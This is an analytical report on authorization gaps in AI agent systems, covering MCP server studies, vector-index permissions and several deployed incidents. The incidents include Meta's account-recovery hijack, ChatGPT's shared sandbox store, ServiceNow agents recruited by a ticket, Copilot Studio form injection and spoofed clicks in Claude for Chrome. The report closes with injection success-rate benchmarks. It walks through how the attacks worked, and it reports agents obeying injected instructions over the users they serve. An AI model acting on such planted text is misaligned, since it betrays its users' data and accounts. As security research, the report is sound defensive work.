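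LlamaIndex works similarly. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the framework returns a message saying so but doesn't record a security event, so an attacker can try out tool names without triggering an alert. The Stripe toolkit deserves the most attention because it moves money. A developer can limit it to certain actions, and the Stripe key can have its own limits. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, currency, customer and other values as the model wrote them.

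If the shop built its assistant on LangChain and relied on these defaults, the framework would check that `refund` exists and that `order_id` and `destination` have the right form. It would then issue the refund whether the card was Ana's or Ben's.

Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher working alone, proposes his own control, ScopeGate, to fill the gap he describes. He read public source code and did not test any live services. He did not examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may perform further checks. He does not claim a CVE, an entry in the public register of known vulnerabilities, for any of the three frameworks.

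A second audit supports his result for LangGraph. *Delegation Without Trust*, written by two employees of the security vendor VotalAI, found that LangGraph 1.2.10 let an agent make calls beyond its task. A script took the place of the model, so the test covered only the framework. The audit also inspected the code that runs tools in two other agent frameworks, CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, and found no built-in limits there either. VotalAI sells a product for this problem, and Mellafe Zuvic also offers one, but anyone can check both results against the named versions.

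Such an audit can show that a particular code path lacks a check, but not that anybody has exploited the gap. If the audit covers a framework, it also can't show that finished applications lack the check, because a developer may have written it inside the tool or the database.

### Whose job is the check?

Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that the missing checks are documented design choices, which leave authorization to the integrator, the developer who builds an application with the framework. *Delegation Without Trust* likewise notes that none of the frameworks it examined claims to be an authorization system. This is a reasonable defence, because LangChain's makers can't know that customer 2041 is Ana or that the shop refunds only the card used for payment, while the shop knows both. If the shop puts the ownership check inside the function that fetches orders, the same check can protect its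 website and its assistant.

This defence explains why a framework can't supply the rule, but not why it runs the tool without one. A framework could refuse to execute any tool that moves money or changes data until the developer has stated who may use it and with which values. It would only have to check that a rule exists, not interpret it. With the audited defaults, a developer who forgets the check gets no warning, and the assistant still works in every demonstration. The integrator has to write the rule, but the framework's defaults affect how often integrators forget to.

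The same question arises with MCP, where independent developers write the servers that agents call. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai et al., 2026) says the fault it found in many servers is not a flaw in the MCP specification. The specification lets a server keep an authorization for later use but doesn't specify whose calls it should cover, so each developer has to decide. The July 2026 revision ties each token to a particular server, according to *Delegation Without Trust*, but doesn't require an agent to narrow its authority when handing work to another agent.

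### One caller's approval, another caller's request

Suppose the shop moves `get_orders` to an MCP server. Ana's assistant connects first, she signs in, and the server stores her approval in its memory. Ben's assistant then calls the same server. If the server checks only that it has a stored approval, it runs Ben's call using Ana's approval. Ben hasn't stolen a password or token, and no model has followed any injected text.

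Huang and colleagues call this fault caller identity confusion. They searched for it in 6,137 MCP server projects (2,421 in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript) from two public collections. They built an automated scanner that finds the points where a tool call enters the server's code. It follows each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for an authorization check along the way. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the scanner runs the server and sends a test call to see whether it succeeds.

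They judged 2,846 servers (46.4 percent) insecure and sorted the faults into three classes. The counts below are sums of the study's figures for each category of server.

| Class | When the server checks | What could happen at the shop | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthNone | Never | Anyone who can reach the server can call `get_orders` | 1,279 |
| AuthCache | Once, after which it stores and reuses the result | Ben's call runs on Ana's earlier approval | 242 |
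| AuthRuntime | During use, but with stored state or incomplete checks | The server checks calls to `refund` but not to `get_orders` | 1,639 |

The classes add up to more than 2,846 because some servers fall into more than one. The category figures cover only 5,400 servers, 2,554 secure and 2,846 insecure. The headline share of 46.4 percent includes the remaining 737 servers in its total, which treats them as not insecure. Without them, the share would be 52.7 percent.

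Huang and colleagues' counts don't support their claim that most MCP servers rely on a stored authorization. AuthCache and AuthRuntime together cover at most 1,881 servers, about 35 percent of those in the breakdown. Having no check at all is much more common than the pure form of the fault the study is named after.

On a sample of 100 projects, the scanner's authorization analysis found 92.3 percent of the relevant cases in Python and 90.1 percent in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false positive rates of 4.2 and 4.8 percent respectively. Errors of that size could change the result for an individual server but are too small to account for the overall result. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Among servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, only 23 of 66 were secure.

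An attacker can exploit an insecure server only if they can send it calls, and can use a cached approval only if a legitimate user has already signed in. Many people run an MCP server on their own laptop for their own use, where an attacker's calls may never reach it. Huang and colleagues worked from published code and ran their tests on their own machines, so their figure describes how developers write servers but doesn't measure how many running servers an attacker can reach.

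A separate review of 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars each found 8 with authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server. Developers of two projects replied that others had already reported similar problems, and a third project had fixed the fault in its latest release. The other five were still in private disclosure.

In one example, a server for the messaging service Slack signs in at startup with a powerful token and shares it across all later calls. Anyone who can call the server can therefore read and post messages with that token, and Slack cannot distinguish those requests from legitimate ones.

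### Servers that don't ask who is calling

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how many MCP servers strangers can reach over the internet. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent each address the opening message of the MCP protocol and kept those that answered correctly, which left 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found only one that was not a usable MCP server.

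Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55 percent) required no authentication, 2,312 used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application limited access to an account elsewhere without revealing the password. A server that doesn't identify the caller can't apply an object-level check, because it has no user to compare with the record. If the shop ran `get_orders` on such a server, anyone who found the address could request order histories one customer number at a time.

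The share of open servers overstates the danger, though. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection and found mostly tests and demonstrations that did not appear to hold sensitive data. But one server exposed a company's internal customer database, which its owners had mistakenly put online without authentication. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The exposure received a CVE number after the researchers reported it.

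One reason is that MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer. The first specification, from November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate callers. The March 2025 revision made OAuth the framework for authentication over the web, and later revisions added more requirements. Zhou and colleagues suggest that many developers built just enough of the sign-in process to make connections work.

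They tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and confirmed 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, was that anyone could register an application with any return address. An application must register this address before it can use OAuth. Once the user approves access, the server sends a one-time code to the address, and the application exchanges the code for a token.

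At the shop, Ben could register an application that has codes sent to his own machine, then send Ana a link to the shop's genuine sign-in page. If she approves the request, Ben receives the code and can exchange it for a token in her name. Even a correct object-level check would then give him her orders, because the token is Ana's. The shop can prevent this by restricting which return addresses an application may register. Two other common flaws make this attack easier. On 81 servers, an application could skip or weaken the step that ties the code to the application that requested it, and 72 servers did not show users the return address before they approved.

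These 119 servers are not a fair sample of all OAuth servers, so the finding that every one had a flaw can't be extended to the rest. Zhou and colleagues could test only servers that let applications register automatically, which 1,118 of the 2,428 did, and the most common flaw is in that feature. They also excluded 316 servers because strict company access controls kept them out, and those servers are likely to be among the better protected. The search engines also miss servers behind company firewalls.

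The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. Their work shows that the faults exist on live, publicly reachable servers, which a source code audit can't show, but it doesn't show whether criminals have exploited them.

### Search indexes that ignore permissions

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions from a collection of documents. The application divides the documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector and adds them to the model's context. The distance between vectors reflects how similar two texts are in meaning, not who may read them.

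Suppose the shop indexes old support conversations so the assistant can reuse their solutions. Ben asks what happens when a courier delivers a parcel to the wrong house. The closest passage is a complaint from Ana that includes her address, and the assistant uses the complaint in its answer. The shop's support software would never have shown Ben that conversation, but the developers copied the text into the index without its access rules. Ben didn't need to give the model a customer number or any instructions.

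*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the problem partly to vector databases, which came onto the market without the access controls that ordinary databases had gained over forty years. Early releases of several had no authentication. Researchers showed in 2023 that a program can reconstruct most of a passage from its vector, so anyone who can read the index can in effect read the documents, even if the index stores only vectors.

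Developers can restore the check by storing an owner or access label with each passage and having the database enforce it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for these systems, reports a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which such a rule reduced leaks between tenants from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries. If the rate counts queries, only two leaked without the rule, so the test is weak evidence of how often such leaks occur. The stronger argument for the rule is that the database applies it to every search, regardless of the question or what the model does with the results.

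The rule works correctly only if the labels are accurate. At the shop, if an employee files Ana's complaint under Ben's customer number, the database will apply the rule as written and show the complaint to Ben. The same survey cites work by Thornton in which defences for one kind of index remained vulnerable when 5 to 10 percent of the documents had randomly corrupted labels. Filters that infer permissions from the wording of a question do even worse. In a test by Byun and colleagues, a confidentiality filter's recall, the share of relevant cases it caught, fell to 74.35 percent when users did not name the project they were asking about.

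## What has happened in deployed products?

In the spring of 2026, criminals exploited a missing authorization check to hijack 20,225 Instagram accounts through an AI support system that Meta ran for people who had lost access. Most of the other public cases come from security researchers, who attacked a product under their own test conditions and then reported the attack to its maker.

### Meta's account recovery assistant

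Meta's AI support system, High Touch Support, sent password reset links to people who could no longer get into their accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*, Meta disclosed the number of hijacked accounts, over 20,000, in a notice filed in Maine. The notice dates the incident to 17 April, and Meta says it identified the flaw on 31 May.

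Krebs on Security (2026) describes the attack based on a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker first used a VPN to make his connection appear to come from near the target's home town. He then requested a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and he used the code to reset the password.

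Suppose the shop's assistant can also help customers who have forgotten their passwords. Ben names Ana's account and gives his own email address. The shop sends a code there, Ben types it into the chat, and the shop lets him choose a new password for Ana's account. Entering the code only shows that Ben can read his own mailbox. To stop him, the shop needs an object-level check that compares his address with the one in Ana's record before it sends anything.

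Meta gave the same cause in its notice. Amber Hannah, a lawyer for the company, wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug "in a separate code path" kept the system from checking whether the address supplied belonged to the account. When it did not, the system sent the reset link there anyway instead of rejecting the request.

That statement is plausible if "the tool" means the assistant's part in the conversation. The assistant passed on a request of a kind Meta built it to handle, and the software behind it should have refused. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes the same gap as a missing safeguard in the interface that the AI could call. The fix is the same under both descriptions. Meta's explanation leaves open whether anyone could have reached the faulty code without the assistant,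 so it is hard to judge how much the AI contributed.

Reports disagree about whether the attack worked on accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to the password. The Decoder reports that the attackers bypassed it entirely. The hackers behind the video said their method failed against such accounts, and according to Meta's notice, only accounts without it were taken over. A 10 June correction to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) states that attackers targeted protected accounts with password resets but did not get into them. The reports probably disagree because the attack got past the reset step on protected accounts, but the new password alone was not enough to log in.

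The start and end dates are less certain than the filing suggests. According to Engadget, the technology news site 404 Media reported that Telegram users had discussed the flaw since March, so the filing's April date may mark the earliest takeover Meta could find. The Decoder reports that Meta disabled the vulnerable functions on the evening of 29 May, two days before the company says it identified the flaw. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, cites reports that takeovers continued into the first week of June.

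Whoever controlled an account could read its direct messages, contact details and date of birth. Meta says it doesn't know what, if anything, the attackers read. Some of them wanted the account names, because short names sell for high prices on underground markets.

Meta disabled the assistant, cancelled the reset links that the faulty process had produced, and told affected users to choose new passwords. Whittaker adds that Meta removed the code path that let the chatbot reset accounts. Meta says it will compare the email address with the account's existing information before relaunching the tool, and that it is reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms. All of these measures concern ordinary software and account handling, and Meta did not propose to make the model harder to persuade.

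However, a strict match would turn away people who have lost both their password and their old mailbox, who are among those account recovery is meant to help. They would need another proof of ownership, such as approval on a device that the owner has already verified, which The Decoder suggests for steps as serious as a password reset.

### Was it prompt injection?

Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, wrote that the attack "hardly even qualifies as a prompt infection", apparently meaning "injection". The Decoder calls it a prompt injection "at its core". The Decoder's account also includes the word "textbook", which comes from a security blog, The CyberSec Guru, and refers to the confused deputy. An attack can be a textbook confused deputy without any injection, as in Hardy's compiler example.

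The published request supports Willison's view. It was for a service that the assistant offered, was worded as a rightful owner might have worded it, and contained no instruction to disregard anything. It resembles Ben's plain request for Ana's orders. The request was malicious because of who sent it, so a human clerk who saw only the message couldn't have told it from a harmless one. The Decoder is right that a language model can't reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious instruction, but greater skill at reading text would not have revealed the sender's identity here.

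The message would count as direct prompt injection if Meta's system prompt had told the assistant to confirm ownership first. Meta's statement that the tool functioned as intended makes such an instruction less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The Decoder also relays a claim, sourced only to the blog The CyberSec Guru, about a second method that uses Facebook's recovery process. Attackers reportedly persuade Meta AI to enter a supposed development mode, then give it fake evidence that someone has compromised the account. That would be a much clearer case of injection, because the attacker persuades the model to ignore its usual rules.

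### A store shared between ChatGPT accounts

On 8 September 2026, Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research, a security company's research arm, published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, about the containers in which ChatGPT runs code. Containers are isolated environments, and those belonging to different accounts are not supposed to communicate.

Containers sometimes need to install software, but OpenAI did not want to give them direct internet access, so it let them fetch packages through an internal service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that this service also let a container attach text to a stored item, which a container working for another account could read moments later. The researchers split text that was too long for one entry into pieces and reassembled it at the other end.

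To use the store against a stranger, an attacker first had to plant an instruction in the victim's session telling ChatGPT to check the store for commands, which it would not otherwise do. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to plant it: a prompt that the victim pastes into a chat, a shared conversation that the victim opens, and a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT that somebody else has configured. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it, fetched the attacker's command, carried it out with the victim's permissions and wrote the result back to the store. In the demonstration, ChatGPT read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session.

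The access flaw was in the package service, which did not separate one account's entries from another's. Gmail was not at fault, because the victim had given ChatGPT permission to read that mailbox. After the initial injection, the flaw let the attacker issue new commands without reaching the victim again and get data back through the same service.

According to eSecurity Planet, the security company Radware demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak in September 2025, in which a malicious email made a ChatGPT agent send inbox data to a server that the attacker controlled. A list of approved addresses, a common defence, can block such a transfer. It would not have blocked Check Point's transfer through the package service, because the containers needed that service for their normal work and it would have been on the list.

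The victim saw one sign of the attack. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that a small label, "Talked to Gmail", appeared with the answer after ChatGPT had read the mail. An observant user could therefore have noticed the theft but not prevented it. OpenAI offers an "Always ask" setting that requires approval before a connected app acts, and eSecurity Planet recommends it for this reason.

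OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the package service, and the channel was already closed when Check Point completed its report. Retiring the service removes the shared store but does not stop a planted instruction from using another return path. OpenAI's confirmation covers only the retirement, and the details of the attack come from Check Point. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), Check Point also says that it demonstrated the flaw before the activity that led to the compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that both cases trace back to the same internal service.

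### A support ticket that recruited other agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist product includes AI agents that can call on one another. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security tools for such platforms, found that text in a ticket could exploit this ability (The Hacker News, November 2025).

Costello set up a user who could create tickets but could not read anyone else's. This user created a ticket and, in its description, asked any agent that read it to copy the contents of another ticket into this one, and to find a more capable agent if necessary. An administrator then asked an agent to categorize the ticket. That agent could read and summarize tickets but not change them, so the system brought in a second agent that manages records. The second agent read the forbidden ticket and copied its contents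 into the user's ticket, where he could read them.

ServiceNow's access rules worked throughout, and no object-level check was missing. The rules stopped the user from opening the other ticket but let the administrator's agents open it, because the administrator was allowed to. By default, the agents run with the authority of the person who starts the conversation, so the user who wrote the malicious ticket could use the administrator's authority. In the shop, Ben's gift note has the same effect during Ana's session, but her session can expose only her own record, while an administrator's can expose everyone's. The flaw is that a request to categorize one ticket gave the agents authority to read and rewrite others.

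The attacker received the data through a field in their own record. No data left the platform, so controls on outgoing email or web traffic would not have detected the attack. In other tests, Costello had agents send data by email and give a malicious user the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

Three defaults allowed the agents to cooperate. The available language models support cooperation, ServiceNow places agents in the same team when a customer deploys them to the same chat channel, and newly published agents are visible to the other agents in their team. Customers can separate the teams and can run powerful tools in supervised mode, in which a person approves each action. Costello found that the attack succeeds only when the tools run without this approval.

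When Costello reported this, ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended. It clarified its documentation, and TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that it would make no other changes. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* adds that ServiceNow emailed its customers about the risk and left the feature on by default. Costello partly agrees with the company. He describes the problem as expected behaviour under certain settings, and he thinks only human approval would fully fix it, which would mean less automation. But he argues that the feature should be off by default.

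Costello's argument about defaults seems right. Customers can't weigh the convenience against the risk if they don't know they have a choice, and he found that administrators often don't know that the system groups their agents into teams. The behaviour itself is well established because ServiceNow confirmed it. It is less certain how many customers run agents this way, and AppOmni has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells a product that monitors these agents.

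ServiceNow treated another of Costello's findings differently. *BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420)* describes an authentication flaw that also let an attacker take control of agents. According to AdExchanger, an outsider who knew only an account holder's email address could impersonate that person, and ServiceNow fixed the flaw quickly. A failed identity check has an obvious fix. In a prompt injection attack, the user is correctly identified but the instructions come from someone else, so the vendor has to decide how much usefulness to give up to reduce the risk. ServiceNow left that decision to its customers.

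### Forms that reached Copilot Studio

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build their own agents. Capsule Security, a security company, found that one of these agents could follow instructions placed in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that the submitted text could override the agent's instructions and make it send data to an attacker's server.

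The flaw, CVE-2026-21520, exposes sensitive information to an attacker who has not signed in, according to the official description reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026). It scores 7.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. The score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality but no change to data, through an attack that requires no account or user action.

Those ratings would also fit the shop's product review, whose author needs no account. The access flaw is harder to name, because the official description does not mention a missing authorization check. In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), Nik Kale, an engineer who works on AI agent security, interprets the case as a confused deputy. On his reading, the agent used its own authority on behalf of the form's author, although nobody with the right to read the data had asked for it to be sent out.

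Kale also relays Capsule's remark that assigning a CVE to a prompt injection in an agent platform is highly unusual for a vendor. A CVE gives customers a number to track and a fix to look for, but it may also lead them to think the problem is over once the vendor has issued a patch. Kale argues that Microsoft closed one route for stolen data but did not fix the confused deputy problem.

Claw Times (2026) reports that the patch of 15 January did not fully prevent data from leaking. Capsule had told Microsoft about the flaw the previous November. Microsoft's ratings, as shown in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), list an official fix, so the claim that it failed needs better support than one news report. The original flaw is better established, since Microsoft rated the report of it as confirmed.

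Capsule found a similar weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, where the injected text came from forms for collecting potential customers' details. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario. It also made human confirmation the default for agent actions that involve email, which applies to any email action prompted by injected text, whichever form the text came from.

The security company Varonis chained three weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, into an attack named SearchLeak, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The attack combined prompt injection with flaws in web software. Copilot's search page treated part of a web address as a prompt, so a link could carry the attacker's instructions, and one click could expose the victim's email, calendar and files. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it (CVE-2026-42824). The victim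 had permission to access the exposed data, as did the victims in the better-known EchoLeak attack on Copilot and the attacks on Google's Gemini through calendar invitations.

### Writing where the model will read

Security testers have described two cases in which an access flaw let one user write into another user's data. Only one led to a stolen account, because the two applications handled the text differently afterwards.

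Sprocket Security tested an appointment assistant in a healthcare product from an unnamed maker. The assistant's backend sent replies to the patient's or employee's browser over a message channel. Only the backend was supposed to write to the channel, but the developers had let every signed-in user run the write command. The command took a chat session number but did not check who owned the session. The testers used a low-privilege account to publish a message into another session. The server also accepted a session number they had made up.

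A message sent this way had the same format as the assistant's own replies, so an attacker could have used it to send a victim to a fake sign-in page. The attacker would have needed the victim's session number, which was long and random and did not appear in any query the testers could find. The testers took the number from a second browser session of their own. Sprocket argues that such numbers often leak through logs, monitoring systems and support tools, and that an ownership check is the only reliable control. This argument is reasonable, but the testers did not find such a leak in this product.

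Sprocket expected the access flaw to lead to prompt injection, since a false message in the conversation should have influenced the model's next answer. The message had no effect on the model because the channel only carried text to the screen. The model received its history from a separate store on the server, which contained only what the user had typed. Direct injection also failed, because the assistant kept returning to appointments whatever the testers wrote. As in Praetorian's test, testers who examined only the model would have missed the access flaw.

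Other products lack that separation. Sprocket cites a study of 17 chatbot plugins in which 8 sent the message history with each request, with no authentication or check for tampering. Someone who can change such a request can change what the model treats as the earlier conversation. Sprocket also compares its finding with a 2025 flaw in the customer service platform Zendesk, whose chat accepted messages for another user's conversation for the same reason.

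In *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, the pseudonymous bug hunter ferreiraklet describes a working attack chain. The target was a dashboard for managing property businesses, with an assistant that answered questions about them. One part of the service let users edit a business's name and price. It identified each record by a sequential number and did not check who owned it. He could rename another customer's business by changing the number.

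The bug hunter had noticed that the chat page turned a special notation in the model's answers into live parts of the web page, including parts that run code, so he stored a name written in that notation. When the owner asked the assistant an ordinary question, the model repeated the name in its answer, and the page ran the code. The code read the owner's access token, which was valid for 30 days, and sent it to the bug hunter's server. He played the victim himself in the final test.

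This is the same sequence as when Ben saved false delivery preferences under Ana's account. But the last stage hardly needed injection. The model repeated the business name because the question was about that business, as it would have with an honest name, and not because it followed an instruction in the name. A filter that looks for instructions to the model might have found nothing. The product needs an ownership check on the edit and a page that displays the model's answer as text.

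The healthcare product had the second of those protections. Its testers also sent code through the message channel, and the web page displayed it as harmless text because the page's software library does so by default. Sprocket warns that a later change to the page could remove this protection without anyone noticing, since the server still accepts the message.

Neither account names the company or reports a fix, so readers have to rely on the testers' word. Sprocket's report is somewhat easier to trust because it lists the attacks that failed, including one that would have been a more dramatic finding.

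### A click that no user made

In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's assistant act on web pages. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, explains that the extension starts any of nine built-in tasks when it detects a click, but did not check that a person had clicked. Another extension in the same browser could imitate the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

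Anthropic wrote the instructions that the model receives here, and the attacker adds no text. The extension accepts a request without verifying who made it. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, and critical for users who let Claude act without asking, because the reading then happens silently.

### How common are such attacks?

A demonstration shows that an attack worked on one version of a product in one configuration, but not how many customers used that configuration or whether a criminal ever tried the same thing. Costello chose which agents to deploy and which user would start them, so his result would be the same whether ten companies or ten thousand had a similar setup.

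Published cases also over-represent successful attacks, because a researcher who finds nothing has little to write about, so they don't show how often agents in general fail. Many of the researchers work for companies that sell a remedy, and this affects which flaws they look for and how they describe the danger. Their employment doesn't make the findings false, and vendors confirmed several of them.

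The lack of known victims is weak evidence that no attacks occurred. Microsoft marked the Copilot Studio flaw as not exploited, but such attacks can be hard to detect because an agent reading records and sending messages for an attacker uses the same tools as one working for its owner. Meta identified its flaw more than six weeks after the first takeover in its filing, though Telegram users had reportedly discussed the flaw since March.

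Security teams sometimes use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. For the Copilot Studio flaw, STAR Labs lists about 1.4 percent and Tenable about 0.1 percent, probably because they recorded the score at different times. The scores are hard to rely on because they differ fourteenfold, and both are forecasts rather than counts of attacks.

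Meta's incident, with 20,225 hijacked accounts, is the only one of these cases with a count of victims. The Decoder classifies it as prompt injection, but Willison does not. It counts as broken access control either way, because Meta attributes the takeovers to a missing comparison of email addresses.

### The main cases compared

The "order" column shows which weakness the attacker used first.

| Product | Access flaw | Attacker's text | Order | Return path | Fix | Who vouches for it |
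|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram account recovery | No comparison of the email address with the account | A plain request in the chat; whether it was injection is disputed | Request, then missing check | Code and reset link sent to the attacker's mailbox | Assistant disabled; Meta promised the comparison before relaunch | Meta, in a legal notice; the attackers' video, as Krebs on Security describes it |
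| ChatGPT | Different accounts could read and write the same store | A pasted prompt, shared conversation or custom GPT | Injection, then access flaw | The shared store | OpenAI retired the package service | Check Point Research; OpenAI confirmed the retirement |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | Agents used an administrator's authority for a ticket author's request | The ticket's description | Injection, then excess authority | The attacker's own ticket | Clearer documentation; default unchanged | AppOmni; ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour |
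| Copilot Studio | The agent used its authority for the author of a form | A form submission | Injection, then excess authority | A server under the attacker's control | Patch in January 2026; its completeness is disputed | Capsule Security; Microsoft confirmed the flaw |
| Healthcare appointment assistant | No ownership check on writing to a chat session | None that reached the model | Access flaw only | None shown; a false message could have led to one | None reported | Sprocket Security alone |
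| Property dashboard | No ownership check on editing a business name | A stored name that the model repeated | Access flaw, then model output | A web request from the victim's browser | None reported | ferreiraklet alone |

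## How often do models follow injected instructions?

In 2026 tests, some models followed none of the injected instructions and others followed all of them. The rate depends on the model, how the attacker words the instructions, how many tries the attacker gets, and what the testers count as a success.

### Attempts, executed calls and breaches

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that succeed. "Succeed" can mean that the model proposed the attacker's tool call, that the application executed it, or that the attacker gained something from it. For the malicious product review, the chance that its author gets other customers' orders is a product of four chances, each conditional on the step before:

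```
P(breach) = P(model reads the text)
          × P(model attempts the call)
          × P(application executes the call)
          × P(attacker gains something from it)
```

Many published rates mainly reflect the second factor. In a payment test by Mellafe Zuvic, two inexpensive models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, both attempted an unauthorized payout in 10 out of 10 trials. A check outside the model refused every attempt, so no money moved.

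The method behind these tests comes from AgentDojo (2024), which gives an agent ordinary tasks, plants attacks in the tool results, and counts how often the attacks redirect the agent. *APort Vault* (2026) reports that AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases.

The measured rate can depend on which test runs are counted. Suppose that out of 100 runs, the assistant never opens the poisoned review in 20, a technical fault prevents a verdict in 10, and the assistant makes the call the attacker wanted in 7. *MetaPI* (2026), which builds injection tests out of existing agent benchmarks, distinguishes three rates. The net rate includes all 100 runs and is 7 percent. The effective rate excludes the 20 runs in which the injected text never reached the model, which gives 8.75 percent. A third rate, used for diagnosis, includes only the 70 runs with a usable verdict and is 10 percent.

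The measured rate also depends on the judge. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark run on 19 models, reports that the attack compromised an average of 19.6 percent of runs according to a language model judge, and 15.4 percent according to a simpler rule-based judge.

### A sweep of 27 models

Mellafe Zuvic summarises tests of 27 models from his own companion benchmark, which contains the full tables. He counted an attack as successful when a model attempted an unauthorized call or reproduced a secret marker from the test data. The tools ran in a sandbox, so the rates measure attempts, not breaches.

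In one comparison, 12 cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for heavy traffic, had a mean attempt rate of 0.603. The mean for 15 flagships, which are more capable and expensive, was 0.189.

Rates varied widely within both groups, so price is a poor guide to how any single model will behave. Among the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the unauthorized action every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 98 percent of trials. The group's mean was 60.3 percent, so the other nine models must have averaged about 47 percent. Among the flagships, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted the action and GLM-5.2 did so in 8.7 percent of trials, but Mellafe Zuvic notes that the flagships also include high outliers.

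He gives no confidence interval for the 0.414 gap between the groups, but a rough bound is possible because every rate lies between 0 and 1. If the models in each group varied as much as the group's mean allows, a 95 percent interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.79. So the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The bound also assumes that the 27 models are a random sample, which they are not, since several come from the same developers.

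The wording of the attack mattered as much as the choice of model. In separate runs, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude injected request with one that presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task.

| Model | Crude request | Presented as part of the task | Increase in percentage points (confidence interval) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% | 71.7 (55.5 to 82.7) | 46 |
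| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% | 57.1 (44.4 to 68.1) | 70 |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% | 43.2 (31.1 to 54.5) | 74 |

Gemma 3 12B would have appeared perfectly safe in a test that used only the crude request. The effect was not consistent in Latam-GPT, a model built for Latin America. The task framing raised its rate in English from 32 to 52 percent, though the adjusted interval includes zero, and lowered its rate in Spanish from 24 to 4 percent. Mellafe Zuvic suspects that the compressed version he ran and its text-based tool format may have affected the result. All of these runs used one author's attacks, one delivery method, and single-turn conversations.

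*INFUSE* offers some independent support. It found that GPT-5, a 2025 model, often treated injected steps as prerequisites of the user's task and carried them out alongside the requested work. GPT-5 finished the requested work in 94.3 percent of attacked runs, so the user would usually have received the expected result. No model in the benchmark explicitly refused in more than 1 percent of runs.

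### Results for frontier models

Anthropic published a comparison of models from different developers in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that reports the model's test results. The comparison uses 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. It grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues organised with several AI developers and government institutes. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models in that competition, and that no model withstood them all.

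| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | – | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran these tests itself, so its lead warrants some caution. However, it tested its own models without their additional safeguards, while the rivals' public services may have included some.

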